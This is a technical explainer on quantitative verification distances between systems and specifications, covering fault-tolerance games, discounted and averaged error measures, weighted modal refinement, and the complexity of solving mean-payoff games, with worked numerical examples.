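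The game also prevents a system from improving its score by doing less, because the distance is 1 unless the fault-free part of the implementation is bisimilar to the nominal model. The system that emits only a's has masking distance 1 from S1 because it cannot produce a b when the refuter asks for one. This strictness is a drawback because a nominal model often leaves choices for the implementation to settle, and any implementation that settles them visibly gets the worst score. The masking distance also does not distinguish between incorrect systems, which all still score 1.

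### What a count of faults leaves out

The masking distance depends on the total number of faults in the worst case, however far apart they are. The robustness distance is a rate, so the score of a system that recovers reflects every new fault it can tolerate. Two flips in the same block defeat the Hamming code, and two flips in the same group defeat triple redundancy. The masking distance would therefore be 1/3 for both, although triple redundancy tolerates more than twice the error rate. The masking distance also doesn't account for how likely each fault is.

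*A Stochastic Game Approach to Masking Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) adds probabilities to the models and replaces the distance with the expected number of "milestones" a system reaches before it fails. A milestone is any event the engineer chooses to count, such as a unit of time or a successful transmission. The verifier tries to maximize this number and the refuter tries to minimize it, so a higher value is now better.

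Their version of the memory cell sometimes refreshes itself by reading the majority value and writing it back to every copy. In each time unit, a fault occurs with probability q and a refresh with probability p. For three copies, let T₀ be the expected time to failure when all the copies agree and T₁ the expected time when one has flipped. Then

T₀ = 1/q + T₁

T₁ = 1/(p + q) + (p/(p + q)) · T₀

The first equation adds the average wait for a fault. In the second, the memory waits for a fault or a refresh, whichever comes first. A fault ends the game, while a refresh restores the starting position. Solving the two equations gives T₀ = (p + 2q)/q², which agrees with the computed results:

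| Copies | Refresh probability 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 2,660 | 260 | 140 |
| 7 | 29,281 | 800 | 300 |

The figures are expected time units before failure, rounded, with a fault probability of 0.05. Three copies with frequent refreshing last 240 time units, while five copies with rare refreshing last only 140. By masking distance, five copies would be better however often they are refreshed (1/4 against 1/3), because refreshing does not change the number of flips the refuter needs.

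An expected total makes sense only if it is finite, so the method applies to systems that are certain to fail eventually. The refuter must also play fairly, meaning that it may not forever ignore an option that keeps coming up. Otherwise, it could read the memory endlessly and no fault would occur. Older distances for probabilistic systems are not adequate substitutes. Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Masking Fault-Tolerance via Fair Stochastic Games*, point out that undiscounted bisimulation metrics, which range from 0 to 1, give the maximum value whenever two models are bound to differ at some point. Every system that eventually fails is then at distance 1 from its nominal model, whether it lasts ten steps or ten million. Discounting removes this problem but gives only a relative score and cannot single out the events that matter to the engineer.

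Both the masking distance and its probabilistic successor treat any visible deviation as a failure. A fail-safe system, which may stop working after a fault but never does anything forbidden, loses the game as soon as it stops. A non-masking system, which may misbehave for a while before it recovers, loses at its first wrong output. Castro and colleagues suggest that similar games could measure these weaker kinds of tolerance, but leave that to future work.

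## Choosing what an error costs and how errors add up

The correctness, coverage and robustness distances weight every penalty equally and then take the long-run average. Engineers can change both the weighting and the averaging. Černý and colleagues also define all three distances with a discounted sum, and later work lets the weight depend on the error. These choices can reverse the ranking of two systems.

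### Four ways of adding errors

The discounted sum multiplies each later cost by a further factor λ, which lies between 0 and 1:

Disc = (1 − λ) · (v₀ + λ·v₁ + λ²·v₂ + …)

The factor 1 − λ in front keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each round of the simulation game has two moves, so with λ = 0.9 a round counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, and the first ten rounds account for 88% of the total weight. Setting λ to 0.9 suits a system that has a 10% chance of shutting down after each move, because each move then counts in proportion to the chance that the system is still running.

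The sum adds the costs without discounting, and the maximum takes the largest single cost. Boker and Henzinger, who study automata that assign numbers to runs, distinguish such schemes by how a step's timing affects its weight. A sum weights every step equally, a discounted sum gives earlier steps more weight, and a long-run average depends only on behaviour in the limit.

These measures can give very different results for two systems that both break the rule of S1 (never more than two b's in a row). System A emits b, b, b once and then only a's. System B emits a's for 20 rounds and then repeats b, b, b, a forever.

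Against system A, the specification player has to cheat once. Discounting makes a later cheat count for less, so the player waits until the third b. With moves numbered from 0, its third reply is move 5. A cheat has weight 2, so the discounted value is 0.1 · 0.9⁵ · 2 ≈ 0.118.

Against system B, the first cheat comes in round 23, at move 45, and contributes 0.1 · 0.9⁴⁵ · 2 ≈ 0.0017. Each later cheat comes eight moves after the previous one and contributes 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 times as much, so the total is 0.0017 / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.003.

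| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 0 | 1/4 |
| Discounted sum, λ = 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.003 |
| Plain sum, 1 per error | 1 | infinite |
| Maximum, 1 per error | 1 | 1 |

By the long-run average, A is perfect and B is bad, while by the discounted sum A is about 40 times worse than B. Someone who will run the system for years should prefer A, and someone who needs it for only ten rounds should prefer B. B needs only three rounds of good behaviour, not 20, for its discounted value to fall below A's. The reversal also depends on λ, so a discounted distance means little unless its discount factor is stated. With λ = 0.99, for example, the values are 0.019 for A and 0.165 for B, which ranks A ahead of B, as the long-run average does.

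Unlike the long-run average, the discounted distance counts errors even when there are only finitely many. If a finite specification does not simulate a finite system, the implementation player can force a cheat within a fixed number of rounds, so the discounted distance is above zero. It may still be tiny, as B shows.

The plain sum is most useful for runs that end. If every wrong label counts as 1, the sum is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two words of equal length differ. The maximum is useful when some errors count more than others, because if all errors count equally it only repeats the yes-or-no verdict.

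### Prices that depend on the error

*Interface Simulation Distances* (2012) replaces the single penalty with an error model, a table that sets a penalty for each pair of labels or forbids the swap. The designer of a server might set a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary grant and 5 for a missing one, and forbid any swap that suppresses an alarm. A player with no permitted answer enters an error state, where every further step incurs the highest penalty in the table.

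Penalties assigned to pairs of labels cannot reflect that the machine overheats a little more with each consecutive b, because its third b and its sixth b carry the same label. The designer can solve this by putting the quantity that matters into the labels. For example, the machine could emit the number of b's since the last a, and the specification could permit any number up to 2. If the penalty for an error is the excess over 2, an a followed by five b's has a total penalty of 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 over six rounds.

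| b's before each a | Average, 1 per error | Average excess | Maximum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2/7 | 10/7 | 4 |

With graded prices, longer runs of b's always score worse, and the odd ranking under equal prices disappears. The distance can now exceed 1.

The penalties for different errors must be consistent with each other for the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality. If emitting b in place of a has a penalty of 1, and emitting c in place of b has a penalty of 1, then emitting c in place of a can have a penalty of at most 2. Otherwise, the total distance across two design steps could exceed the sum of the distances for each step.

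The maximum does not add up errors over time. For this reason, Castro and colleagues reject ε-bisimulations as a measure of fault tolerance over time. An ε-bisimulation relates two probabilistic systems if their probabilities never differ by more than ε at any single step. By this standard, a component that fails with probability 0.01 at each step is within 0.01 of a perfect one, but it has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps.

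### From traces to systems

Fahrenberg and Legay (2014), in *The Quantitative Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectrum*, argue that a theory of quantitative verification should work however engineers measure differences. They therefore treat the measure, like the system itself, as an input. It takes the form of a trace distance, which is a directed metric on traces. The maximum, the discounted sum and the long-run average all give trace distances once the labels have numerical values. Another trace distance is the Cantor distance, 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of labels that match before the first mismatch. By this measure, system A is at distance 1/3 from S1 and system B is at distance 1/23.

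A game then turns the trace distance into a distance between systems. The first player builds a trace in one system, step by step, and the second player answers each step with a step in the other system. The labels may differ. The value of the play is the distance between the two finished traces, which the first player tries to maximize and the second to minimize. Different limits on the first player give different distances:

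- For the simulation distance, the first player always moves in the implementation.
- For the bisimulation distance, the first player may switch to the other system in any round, and the second player then answers in the one left free.
- For the trace inclusion distance, the first player moves in the implementation and may not react to the second player's answers. This amounts to choosing a whole trace in advance, so the result is the distance from the implementation's worst trace to the nearest trace of the specification.

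If every wrong label costs 1 and the costs are averaged over the long run, the simulation distance is the correctness distance. Two pairs of systems from earlier show how the three distances differ under that measure:

| Implementation and specification | Trace inclusion | Simulation | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle b, b, a and S1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System that emits a, then b or c, and the specification with two a-edges | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

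The cycle never breaks the rule of S1, but in the bisimulation game the first player can move in S1 and emit labels that the cycle cannot match. In the other pair, the two a-edges cause a false alarm, which produces both values of 1/2.

For every pair of systems and every trace distance, the values never fall from left to right, because extra options can only help the first player. Fahrenberg and Legay place the three distances, with many intermediate ones, in a quantitative linear-time–branching-time spectrum. It extends Rob van Glabbeek's ordering of the yes-or-no relations between systems, which runs from those that compare whole traces ("linear time") to those that also compare the choices made along the way ("branching time"). An arrow in the spectrum from one distance to another means that the first is at least as large as the second for every pair of systems.

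Some distances in the spectrum have no fixed order by size. For example, one distance is the larger of the simulation distances in the two directions, while another, the ready simulation distance, lets the first player switch systems once, for a single final move. Either can be larger than the other, depending on the systems compared.

### Close under one distance, far under another

The arrows give bounds in one direction only. A small simulation distance guarantees a small trace inclusion distance, but not the reverse. Fahrenberg and Legay formalize this by proving that the distances in the spectrum are in general "topologically inequivalent". Two distances are topologically equivalent if any sequence of systems that converges to a target under one also converges to it under the other. Equivalent distances are zero for the same pairs of systems. Fahrenberg (2022) notes in *A Generic Approach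 to Quantitative Verification* that when two distances are inequivalent, one may be zero while the other is infinite.

The proof reuses known counterexamples from ordinary verification. If two systems satisfy trace inclusion but not simulation, their trace inclusion distance is zero but their simulation distance is nonzero. The argument works only if the trace distance is zero just for identical traces. The long-run average doesn't meet this condition because it ignores any finite number of differences, but the pair with two a-edges shows the same gap directly.

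How errors are added up can cause an equally large disagreement. Suppose a clock should tick once a second and each tick takes slightly too long. If an engineer keeps halving the delay, the maximum error per tick approaches zero, but the undiscounted sum over an endless run remains infinite. Fahrenberg proves that the maximum, the sum and a third measure, the maximum lead, are topologically inequivalent without discounting. With a fixed discount factor, each is at most a constant multiple of the others, so a small enough value under one guarantees a small value under all three.

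Despite that guarantee, the numbers are not interchangeable. In one of Fahrenberg's examples, with numerical labels and a discount factor of 0.9, the trace inclusion distance between the same two systems is 3.6 by the maximum, about 17.0 by the sum and about 4.5 by the maximum lead. Comparing the systems move by move instead of by whole traces raises the distance to 5.4 by the maximum and 19.9 by the sum.

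### When the labels are times

When labels are numbers, it is natural to measure an error by its size. The railway crossings at distances 0, 2 and 59 from their specification are an example, although Fahrenberg and colleagues note that such values depend on how one measures. For a single train, the maximum and the plain sum of the missing seconds are equal. If trains keep coming, the maximum is still 2 for one faulty crossing and 59 for the other, but the plain sum is infinite for both, so it no longer distinguishes the acceptable crossing from the dangerous one.

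For timing errors, the engineer also has to decide whether to compare the length of each step or the total time elapsed. The maximum lead compares elapsed time, taking the largest gap between the two traces' running totals of step durations. If one system's steps all last one second and the other's alternate between zero and two seconds, every step is off by a second, but the lead never exceeds one second because successive errors cancel.

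*Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems* (Chatterjee and Prabhu, 2012) also measures time from the start of the run, and defines three distances. The maximal mismatch is the largest gap between the times of matching events. The eventual mismatch is the largest gap that remains after any finite starting period is ignored. The average mismatch is the long-run average gap per event. All three are infinite if the events themselves do not match.

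In the first example, one system leaves its starting state at time 10 and the other at time 1, a gap of 9. Both reach the third state at time 10, and from then on the second system can match the first exactly. In another example, a similar pair of systems returns to the start after the third state, so the gap recurs and affects one event in three.

| Example | Maximal | Eventual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
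| Gap of 9 once, at the start | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap of 9 at every third event | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Measuring only the maximal mismatch would not distinguish a problem at start-up from one that never goes away. Chatterjee and Prabhu warn that reducing one of the three mismatches may increase the others.

Measuring on a common clock makes even slow drift add up to a large error. If the nth event happens at n seconds in one system and at 2n seconds in the other, the gap at that event is n seconds, so the maximal mismatch is infinite. Comparing step lengths instead gives an error of one second at every step. This suits an alarm that must sound within a second of a sensor reading, but two machines that must meet on an assembly line need to be compared on a common clock.

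A timed model can also contain Zeno runs, in which infinitely many events take place in a finite time. Chatterjee and Prabhu exclude these runs, which no physical system could produce. Otherwise, the system in the first example could loop in its second state while time stood still, and the eventual mismatch would be 9 instead of 0.

### Adding errors across branches

All these distances measure the worst run. *Tree Automata Acceptance up to Measurable Defect* instead adds up defects across the branches of a program's behaviour. The program is a binary tree in which each node is a leaf or has two successors, and the specification is an automaton that reads the tree from the root down. The verifier, who wants the tree accepted, starts with a defect budget ε between 0 and 1. At each branching, the verifier assigns a budget to each successor, and a fixed function f combines the two into the amount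 used. The falsifier then chooses which successor to examine. A mismatch at a node uses a budget of 1.

If f is the average of the two budgets, a mismatch at depth n requires a budget of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the specification forbids nodes labelled "error", and a tree has one such node at depth 2 and another, on a different branch, at depth 3. The smallest sufficient budget is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If each branching is a fair coin toss, this is the probability that a run reaches an error. Further errors below the first one on a branch add nothing. If f took the larger budget instead of the average, any reachable error would require the full budget of 1, and the result would again be just yes or no.

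The paper's main theorem states that an automaton accepts a tree with defect at most ε exactly when it accepts outright some tree within bisimulation distance ε of the original. In the example, cutting the tree off at each error node produces such a tree, so the budget also measures how much of the program would have to change. The theorem assumes that the automaton never gets stuck and accepts every infinite run, so it does not cover rules that require something to keep happening.

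### A short guide to choosing

Price the errors before choosing how to add them. Equal prices are adequate if any error needs the same repair. If size matters, put the quantity at stake (a delay, a temperature, a sum of money) into the labels and charge for the excess. Then choose by how the system will be used:

- For a system that runs indefinitely and can survive isolated errors, use the long-run average, together with a yes-or-no check to catch the errors it ignores.
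- For a system that may soon be shut down or replaced, use a discounted sum, with λ set to the chance that it survives each move.
- For a task that ends, where every error has a cost, use the plain sum.
- Where one large error does the damage, use the maximum with graded prices.
- For events that must stay in step with a common clock, use the maximal mismatch, or the eventual mismatch if problems at start-up do not matter.

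The engineer chooses the game last. Trace inclusion is enough if only the finished record of a run matters. Simulation is the usual substitute for trace inclusion, though it can raise false alarms. Bisimulation suits a system that must offer everything its specification offers. When ranking candidates, such as several trained policies, it helps to compare the rankings under two measures that both seem reasonable. If the order changes, the engineer has to decide which errors matter more before using either measure to choose.

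## Distances between two specifications

The distances so far compare a finished system with its specification, but engineers rarely get from one to the other in a single step when a design is large. In stepwise refinement, they start with a loose specification that leaves many choices open, replace it with a stricter one that settles some of them, and continue until they reach an implementation. In *Weighted Modal Transition Systems*, Bauer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2012) say this is necessary for systems such as a modern airplane's communication system, which can have more than 10⁹⁰⁰ states, too many for any tool to check as a whole. Checking one design step at a time is more manageable, but it requires comparing two specifications.

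### Allowed moves and required moves

A specification like S1 only limits behaviour, so it permits b's but does not require any. A modal transition system can also require behaviour, because it has two kinds of move, allowed ("may") and required ("must"). Every required move is also allowed. An implementation has to include the required moves, but it may include or omit moves that are only allowed. In an implementation every allowed move is required, so no choices remain.

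In the weighted form, each label consists of an action and an interval of whole numbers. The numbers might stand for time, energy or money. An implementation has a single number in place of each interval. Bauer and colleagues' main example is an email system that must receive an email within 1 to 3 time units and deliver it within 1 to 4. In between, it may check the email, for instance for viruses, and the check can take up to 5 time units.

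Let L be a loose specification and D a more detailed one. D refines L in the yes-or-no sense if there is a relation between their states that contains the pair of starting states and satisfies two conditions for every pair (s, t) in it:

- Every allowed move of s has a matching allowed move of t.
- Every required move of t has a matching required move of s.

Two moves match if they have the same action, the interval in D lies inside the interval in L, and the moves lead to another pair in the relation. If neither specification requires any moves, only the condition on allowed moves remains, and refinement is the same as simulation. If both are implementations, refinement is the same as bisimulation.

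Bauer and colleagues compare four candidate implementations of the email system. The first can check an email forever without delivering it. The second takes one time unit too long to receive an email, and the third takes one unit too long to deliver an email after checking it. The fourth meets the specification. Yes-or-no refinement rejects the first three without distinguishing between them. The refinement distance is infinite for the first, finite for the second, and smaller for the third because its delay happens later in the run.

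### The equation

The distance between two labels with the same action is the largest amount by which a number permitted in D can fall outside the interval in L. For an interval [x₁, y₁] in D and [x₂, y₂] in L, this is

max(x₂ − x₁, y₁ − y₂, 0)

If the actions differ, the distance is infinite. The refinement distance from a state s of D to a state t of L is then the least solution of

d(s, t) = max(A, R)

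A = max over allowed moves s → s′, min over allowed moves t → t′, of [label distance + λ · d(s′, t′)]

R = max over required moves t → t′, min over required moves s → s′, of [label distance + λ · d(s′, t′)]

(Specifications with infinitely many moves need suprema and infima instead of maxima and minima.)

The term A matches each allowed move of D with the allowed move of L that gives the smallest distance, and takes the largest of these distances. If L has no move with that action, A is infinite. The term R likewise matches each required move of L with the closest required move of D, and is infinite if D has dropped the requirement. Both terms count the mismatch at the current step in full and multiply everything after it by λ, as in a discounted sum. Bauer and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − λ that kept the earlier discounted distances between 0 and 1, so these values can be any size.

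The equation defines d in terms of itself, and infinity is often an extra solution. For example, infinity equals 2 + 0.9 times infinity. The definition therefore takes the least solution.

### A worked example

Let L be the email specification with the three states waiting, received and checked. Suppose a design team writes a stricter version, D, with the same states. D makes the check compulsory but lets it take up to 7 time units.

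| Move | In L | In D | Label distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive (waiting to received) | required, [1, 3] | required, [2, 3] | 0 |
| Check (received to checked) | allowed, [0, 5] | required, [1, 7] | 2 |
| Deliver (received or checked to waiting) | required, [1, 4] | required, [1, 3] | 0 |

Write w, r and c for the distances from D to L when both are in the waiting, received and checked states. With λ = 0.9, the equation becomes

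w = 0.9 · r

r = max(0.9 · w, 2 + 0.9 · c)

c = 0.9 · w

In the received state, D can deliver at once, which adds no error, or check first, which adds 2. Starting with zeros and repeatedly substituting the latest values into the right-hand sides gives the least solution.

| Substitutions | w | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2 | 1.62 |
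| 4 | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 3.46 | 1.62 |
| 30 | 6.36 | 7.07 | 5.72 |
| Limit | 6.64 | 7.38 | 5.98 |

The values converge because each trip around the cycle multiplies later errors by 0.9³, or 0.729. The check always gives the larger value, so w = 1.8 + 0.729 · w, which gives w = 1.8/0.271 ≈ 6.64. Both specifications start in the waiting state, so the distance from D to L is 6.64. This is the discounted total of a 2-unit overrun on every email, not the delay of any single email. With λ = 0.5, the distance would be 1.14.

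The distance from L to D is infinite because L permits systems without the check that D requires.

### What the distance guarantees

If the refinement distance from D to L is 6.64, every implementation of D lies within 6.64 of some implementation of L. Bauer and colleagues prove this by taking an implementation of D, keeping its structure, and changing every number that L forbids to the nearest one that L permits. For example, an implementation of D that spends 7 time units on each check becomes one that spends 5.

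A similar bound holds for logical properties. Bauer and colleagues assign each formula in a simple logic a value that measures how far a specification is from satisfying it, where 0 means full satisfaction. A formula's value for D is at most its value for L plus the distance from D to L, so if L fully satisfies a formula, the formula's value for D is at most 6.64.

The true gap between the implementations may be smaller than the refinement distance. Bauer and colleagues call this gap the thorough refinement distance. It is the largest distance from any implementation of D to the nearest implementation of L. They give a pair of specifications for which the thorough refinement distance is 0 while the refinement distance is infinite.

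A variant of the email system shows how this can happen. Suppose one specification has a single receive move, which leads to a state where a check is optional. A second specification has two receive moves, one to a state that requires a check and the other to a state that forbids it. Any actual system either can check an email or cannot, so the second specification permits every system that the first one permits. But computing the refinement distance requires matching the state where the check is optional with one of the two states in the second specification. The distance is infinite either way, because the first specification lacks the requirement in one state, and the other state forbids the check that the first specification allows. As with the false alarms of the simulation game, the cause is that the specification player has to commit too early.

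The two distances are equal whenever the looser specification is deterministic, as L is, so 6.64 is exact. Making a specification deterministic first can change the distance. The usual method merges alternative moves with the same action, and Bauer and colleagues give an example in which this raises the distance to a third specification from 3 to 5.7. Before the merger, a run could go wrong by 3 at either the first step or the second, but afterwards it can go wrong at both, which gives 3 + 0.9 · 3 = 5.7. They also prove that no other method avoids the problem in general. The upper bound is used because the thorough distance is EXPTIME-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved in exponential time.

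### Loosening a specification on purpose

When the distance is small, it is sometimes sensible to change the specification. Widening it extends every interval by δ at both ends and leaves the moves unchanged. Every implementation of the widened specification lies within δ/(1 − λ) of the original, which is 10 when δ = 1 and λ = 0.9.

The reverse does not hold. A system that takes 8 time units to receive its first email and then behaves perfectly is at distance 5 from L, but widening L by 1 does not admit it, because 8 is outside the new interval [0, 4]. A bound on the distance allows small errors everywhere, as widening does, but it also allows a large error that happens once.

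### Building systems from parts

Separate teams usually refine separate components, so the distances must remain meaningful when the components are combined. In parallel composition, two components run side by side and perform each shared action jointly. If the numbers stand for energy, their intervals add up. Bauer and colleagues prove that the combined system's distance is then at most the sum of the components' distances. If one component is within 1 of its specification and another is within 2, the combined system is within 3 of the combined specification. The distance can be smaller, since one component's overuse may offset another's underuse. *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues, 2014) extends the result to other distances and other ways of combining numbers, such as taking the longer of two durations.

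Given a specification of the whole system and one existing component, the quotient is the loosest specification that the missing component can have. Suppose the whole system may use 3 to 8 units of energy per action and the existing component uses 1 to 2. The quotient is then 2 to 6. If a supplier delivers a component that uses 2 to 7, it exceeds the quotient by 1, and the assembled system uses 3 to 9, which is also 1 over its limit. Bauer and colleagues prove that the missing component's distance from the quotient always equals the assembled system's distance from the overall specification, provided that the existing component is deterministic and the first distance is finite. A buyer can therefore use the quotient to judge a part before assembling the system.

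A quotient may not exist because the overall specification is too tight. If the whole system must use 0 to 1 units and the existing component may use 0 to 2, no missing component can make the system meet its specification. Relaxing the overall limit to 2 makes a quotient possible, but the missing component must then use 0 units.

Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues remove the condition that the existing component be deterministic. They use disjunctive modal transition systems, which can require at least one of several moves without specifying which one. For example, a specification can require a server that has received a request to either grant it or do more work on it.

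### Why conjunction fails

A design often has to satisfy several specifications at once, such as one for safety and one for speed. Their conjunction is the specification that permits exactly the systems that satisfy all of them. A system can be close to each specification and still be infinitely far from their conjunction.

Suppose one specification allows an optional check to take 0 to 1 time units, and another allows the same check to take 3 to 4. A system whose check takes 2 misses each interval by 1. No duration satisfies both specifications, so their conjunction does not allow the check, and the system is at an infinite distance from it. In Bauer and colleagues' example, the two separate distances are also both 1, and the distance to the conjunction is also infinite. They prove that changing the definition of conjunction would not help, because any version that is correct in the yes-or-no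 sense has the same problem. Their counterexample applies to a large class of distances, and they conclude that the limitation is fundamental.

A system close to a conjunction is still close to each of its parts, because the distance to the conjunction is never less than the distance to any part. For disjunction, Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues show that the distance from "D₁ or D₂" to a third specification equals the larger of the distances from D₁ and D₂ to that specification.

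Engineers can widen the specifications before combining them. *A Robust Specification Theory for Modal Event-Clock Automata* (2012) includes widening among its basic operations for real-time systems, and Fahrenberg notes that conjunction becomes usable there when combined with widening. In the example above, widening both intervals by 1 makes them overlap at exactly 2, so the conjunction of the widened specifications accepts the system.

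### Refinement in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, a correct specification can still give the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) introduces AutoSpec, a program that refines such a specification by searching for a stricter one that is easier to learn from. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

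Refinement in AutoSpec is a yes-or-no relation that requires every run satisfying the new specification to satisfy the original too. The probability that a policy satisfies the new specification is therefore a lower bound on the probability that it satisfies the original. The relation doesn't measure how much stricter the new specification is. A distance based on runs would always be 0 from the new specification to the original, so only the distance from the original to the new one would show how much permitted behaviour AutoSpec had ruled out.

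AutoSpec takes tasks made up of stages, each of which tells the agent to reach one region while staying inside another. It represents them as a graph with regions as nodes and stages as edges. After training a policy for each edge, it looks for edges where the policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold. It then samples runs on such an edge and tries four repairs in order, stopping at the first that lifts the success rate above the threshold:

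1. Shrink the target region to the part that runs actually reached, and remove places where runs failed from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to the side from which runs succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another node that already leads to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that each repair yields a refinement. They tested AutoSpec on a simulated grid of 100 rooms, with doors and target regions placed at random in each of five trials. The learning algorithm DiRL completed the task about 20% of the time on its own. With AutoSpec, it completed the task about 60% of the time according to the main text, or about 50% according to the appendix.

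The repairs depend on some successful runs to learn from. On another 100-room task, Ambadkar and colleagues paired AutoSpec with a different algorithm, LSTS, which spreads its exploration over all the edges at once. Several edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

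## Computing the distance for small and large systems

A program computes the correctness distance by combining the two systems into a single game, attaching the penalties to the game's moves, and solving the game. The same procedure computes the coverage distance if the systems are swapped, and the robustness distance if each round has an extra move that permits or forbids a fault.

### Solving the game

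A position in the combined game records the current state of each system and whose turn it is. On the specification player's turn, it also records the label the implementation just emitted. As before, a cheating move has weight 2 and every other move has weight 0. The result is a mean-payoff game, in which two players move a token around a finite graph and compete over the long-run average weight of the edges it crosses.

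For S1 and the cycle b, b, b, a, the implementation player has 4 × 3 = 12 positions and the specification player also has 12. Optimal play passes through eight of these 24 positions and then repeats. The sixth of the eight moves has weight 2 and the others have weight 0, so the value is 2/8, or 1/4.

Černý and colleagues find the value of a larger game with an algorithm that Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson published in 1996. It gives every position the number 0, then updates all the numbers in repeated passes. At a position where the implementation player moves, the new number is the largest among the positions one move away. Where the specification player moves, it is the smallest sum of a move's weight and the number at the position that move reaches. After k passes, each number is the total penalty over k moves of optimal play from that position, and dividing it by k gives an estimate of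 the value. In the example, the estimate for the starting position is 0.2 after 10 passes, 0.24 after 100 and 0.25 after 1,000.

Rounding the estimate gives the exact value. In a game with N positions and largest weight W, the error after k passes is at most 2NW/k. The value is the average weight around some cycle, so it is a fraction with a denominator of at most N, and two different fractions of this kind are more than 1/N² apart. After 4N³W passes, the error is less than half that gap, so only one such fraction is close enough to the estimate to be the value. Each pass examines each of the M moves once, so the total time grows as N³ · M · W.

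For a discounted sum, each pass also multiplies the number at the next position by λ. The error shrinks by the factor λ on every pass, and the method takes polynomial time if λ is fixed.

### Why small penalties matter

The running time grows with W, which can be a problem when weights are large. A weight of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but it makes the bound a million times larger. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games with arbitrary weights. Deciding whether the value exceeds a given threshold is in NP ∩ co-NP, so either answer has a short proof, a good strategy for one of the players, that a computer can check quickly.

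In September 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm for the general problem. It is quasipolynomial, meaning that its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it with related algorithms for stochastic and parity games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) solves mean-payoff games another way, by computing fixed points. A polynomial algorithm may follow from linear programming. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) explains that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of steps does not depend on the size of the numbers, would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it were combinatorial. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm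 in November, so the remaining question is whether that algorithm is combinatorial.

Simulation distances avoid this difficulty because their only weights are 0 and 2. Let the implementation have states S and edges E, and let the specification have states S′ and edges E′. Černý and colleagues give the bound

O((|S||S′|)³ · (|E||S′| + |E′||S|))

which treats the number of labels as fixed. Large weights return only if an engineer assigns very unequal penalties to different errors. Only the ratios matter, so penalties of 500 and 1,000 can be entered as 1 and 2.

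A solver also finds an optimal strategy for each player, and both are worth keeping. The implementation player's strategy shows how to produce the run with the most frequent errors, which is useful for debugging. Given both strategies, a second program can check the result quickly. Dorfman and Zwick prove that, in general, finding the strategies from the values alone is as hard as solving the game.

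### From a thousand states to a million

S1 has 3 states and 5 edges. For an implementation with 1,000 states and 2,000 edges, the bound is

3,000³ · (2,000 · 3 + 5 · 1,000) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ steps

At a billion steps per second, that would take about three and a half days. The bound grows with the fourth power of the implementation's size. A model extracted from a trained policy may have a million states and two million edges, which would need 3 × 10²⁶ steps, or about nine billion years.

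These are worst-case figures for an old algorithm. An engineer may only need to know whether the distance is above 1/10, which is an easier question. If we multiply every weight by 10 and then subtract 1, the distance is above 1/10 exactly when the new game has a positive value. An algorithm that Luboš Brim and colleagues published in 2011 checks this in a number of steps proportional to N · M · W. By this bound, the smaller system takes about three seconds and the larger one about a month.

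Knowing the specification player's best strategy saves even more time. For S1, it is to cheat only on a third b in a row. With that strategy fixed, only the implementation player still has choices, and the problem is to find the cycle with the largest share of cheats. Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm does this in a number of steps proportional to N · M, or about five hours for the million-state system. For other specifications, fixing a strategy for the specification player gives an upper bound on the distance, even if the strategy isn't optimal, and fixing one for the implementation player gives a lower bound.

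### The cost of fairness

Adding a Büchi condition, which requires certain states to recur, does not change the bound. Černý and colleagues combine the two systems' conditions into one parity condition with at most three ranks. An algorithm for mean-payoff parity games solves games with so few ranks in polynomial time.

Streett conditions take far more computation. Translating them into a parity condition can require a game with 2^O(n log n) positions, where n = |S||S′|, because each position must record the order in which earlier states last appeared. If the constant hidden in the exponent is 1, the four-state cycle and S1 give about 9 × 10¹² positions. For the thousand-state implementation, the number of positions has more than 10,000 digits. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games*, by Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, gives a faster way to solve the translated game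 but does not make it smaller.

### Other distances from the same construction

Fahrenberg and colleagues extend the method to the other branching distances, which compare systems move by move. Their definition has the players build two paths, one in each system. The combined game reduces this to a single path, because each position stores the last label and the answering move can therefore have the label difference as its weight. For bisimulation, a position also stores which system the first player moved in. The final step depends on how errors add up:

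| Measure | Complexity with arbitrary weights |
|---|---|
| Maximum | polynomial |
| Cantor distance | polynomial |
| Discounted sum | NP ∩ co-NP |
| Long-run average | NP ∩ co-NP |
| Maximum lead | nondeterministic exponential time |

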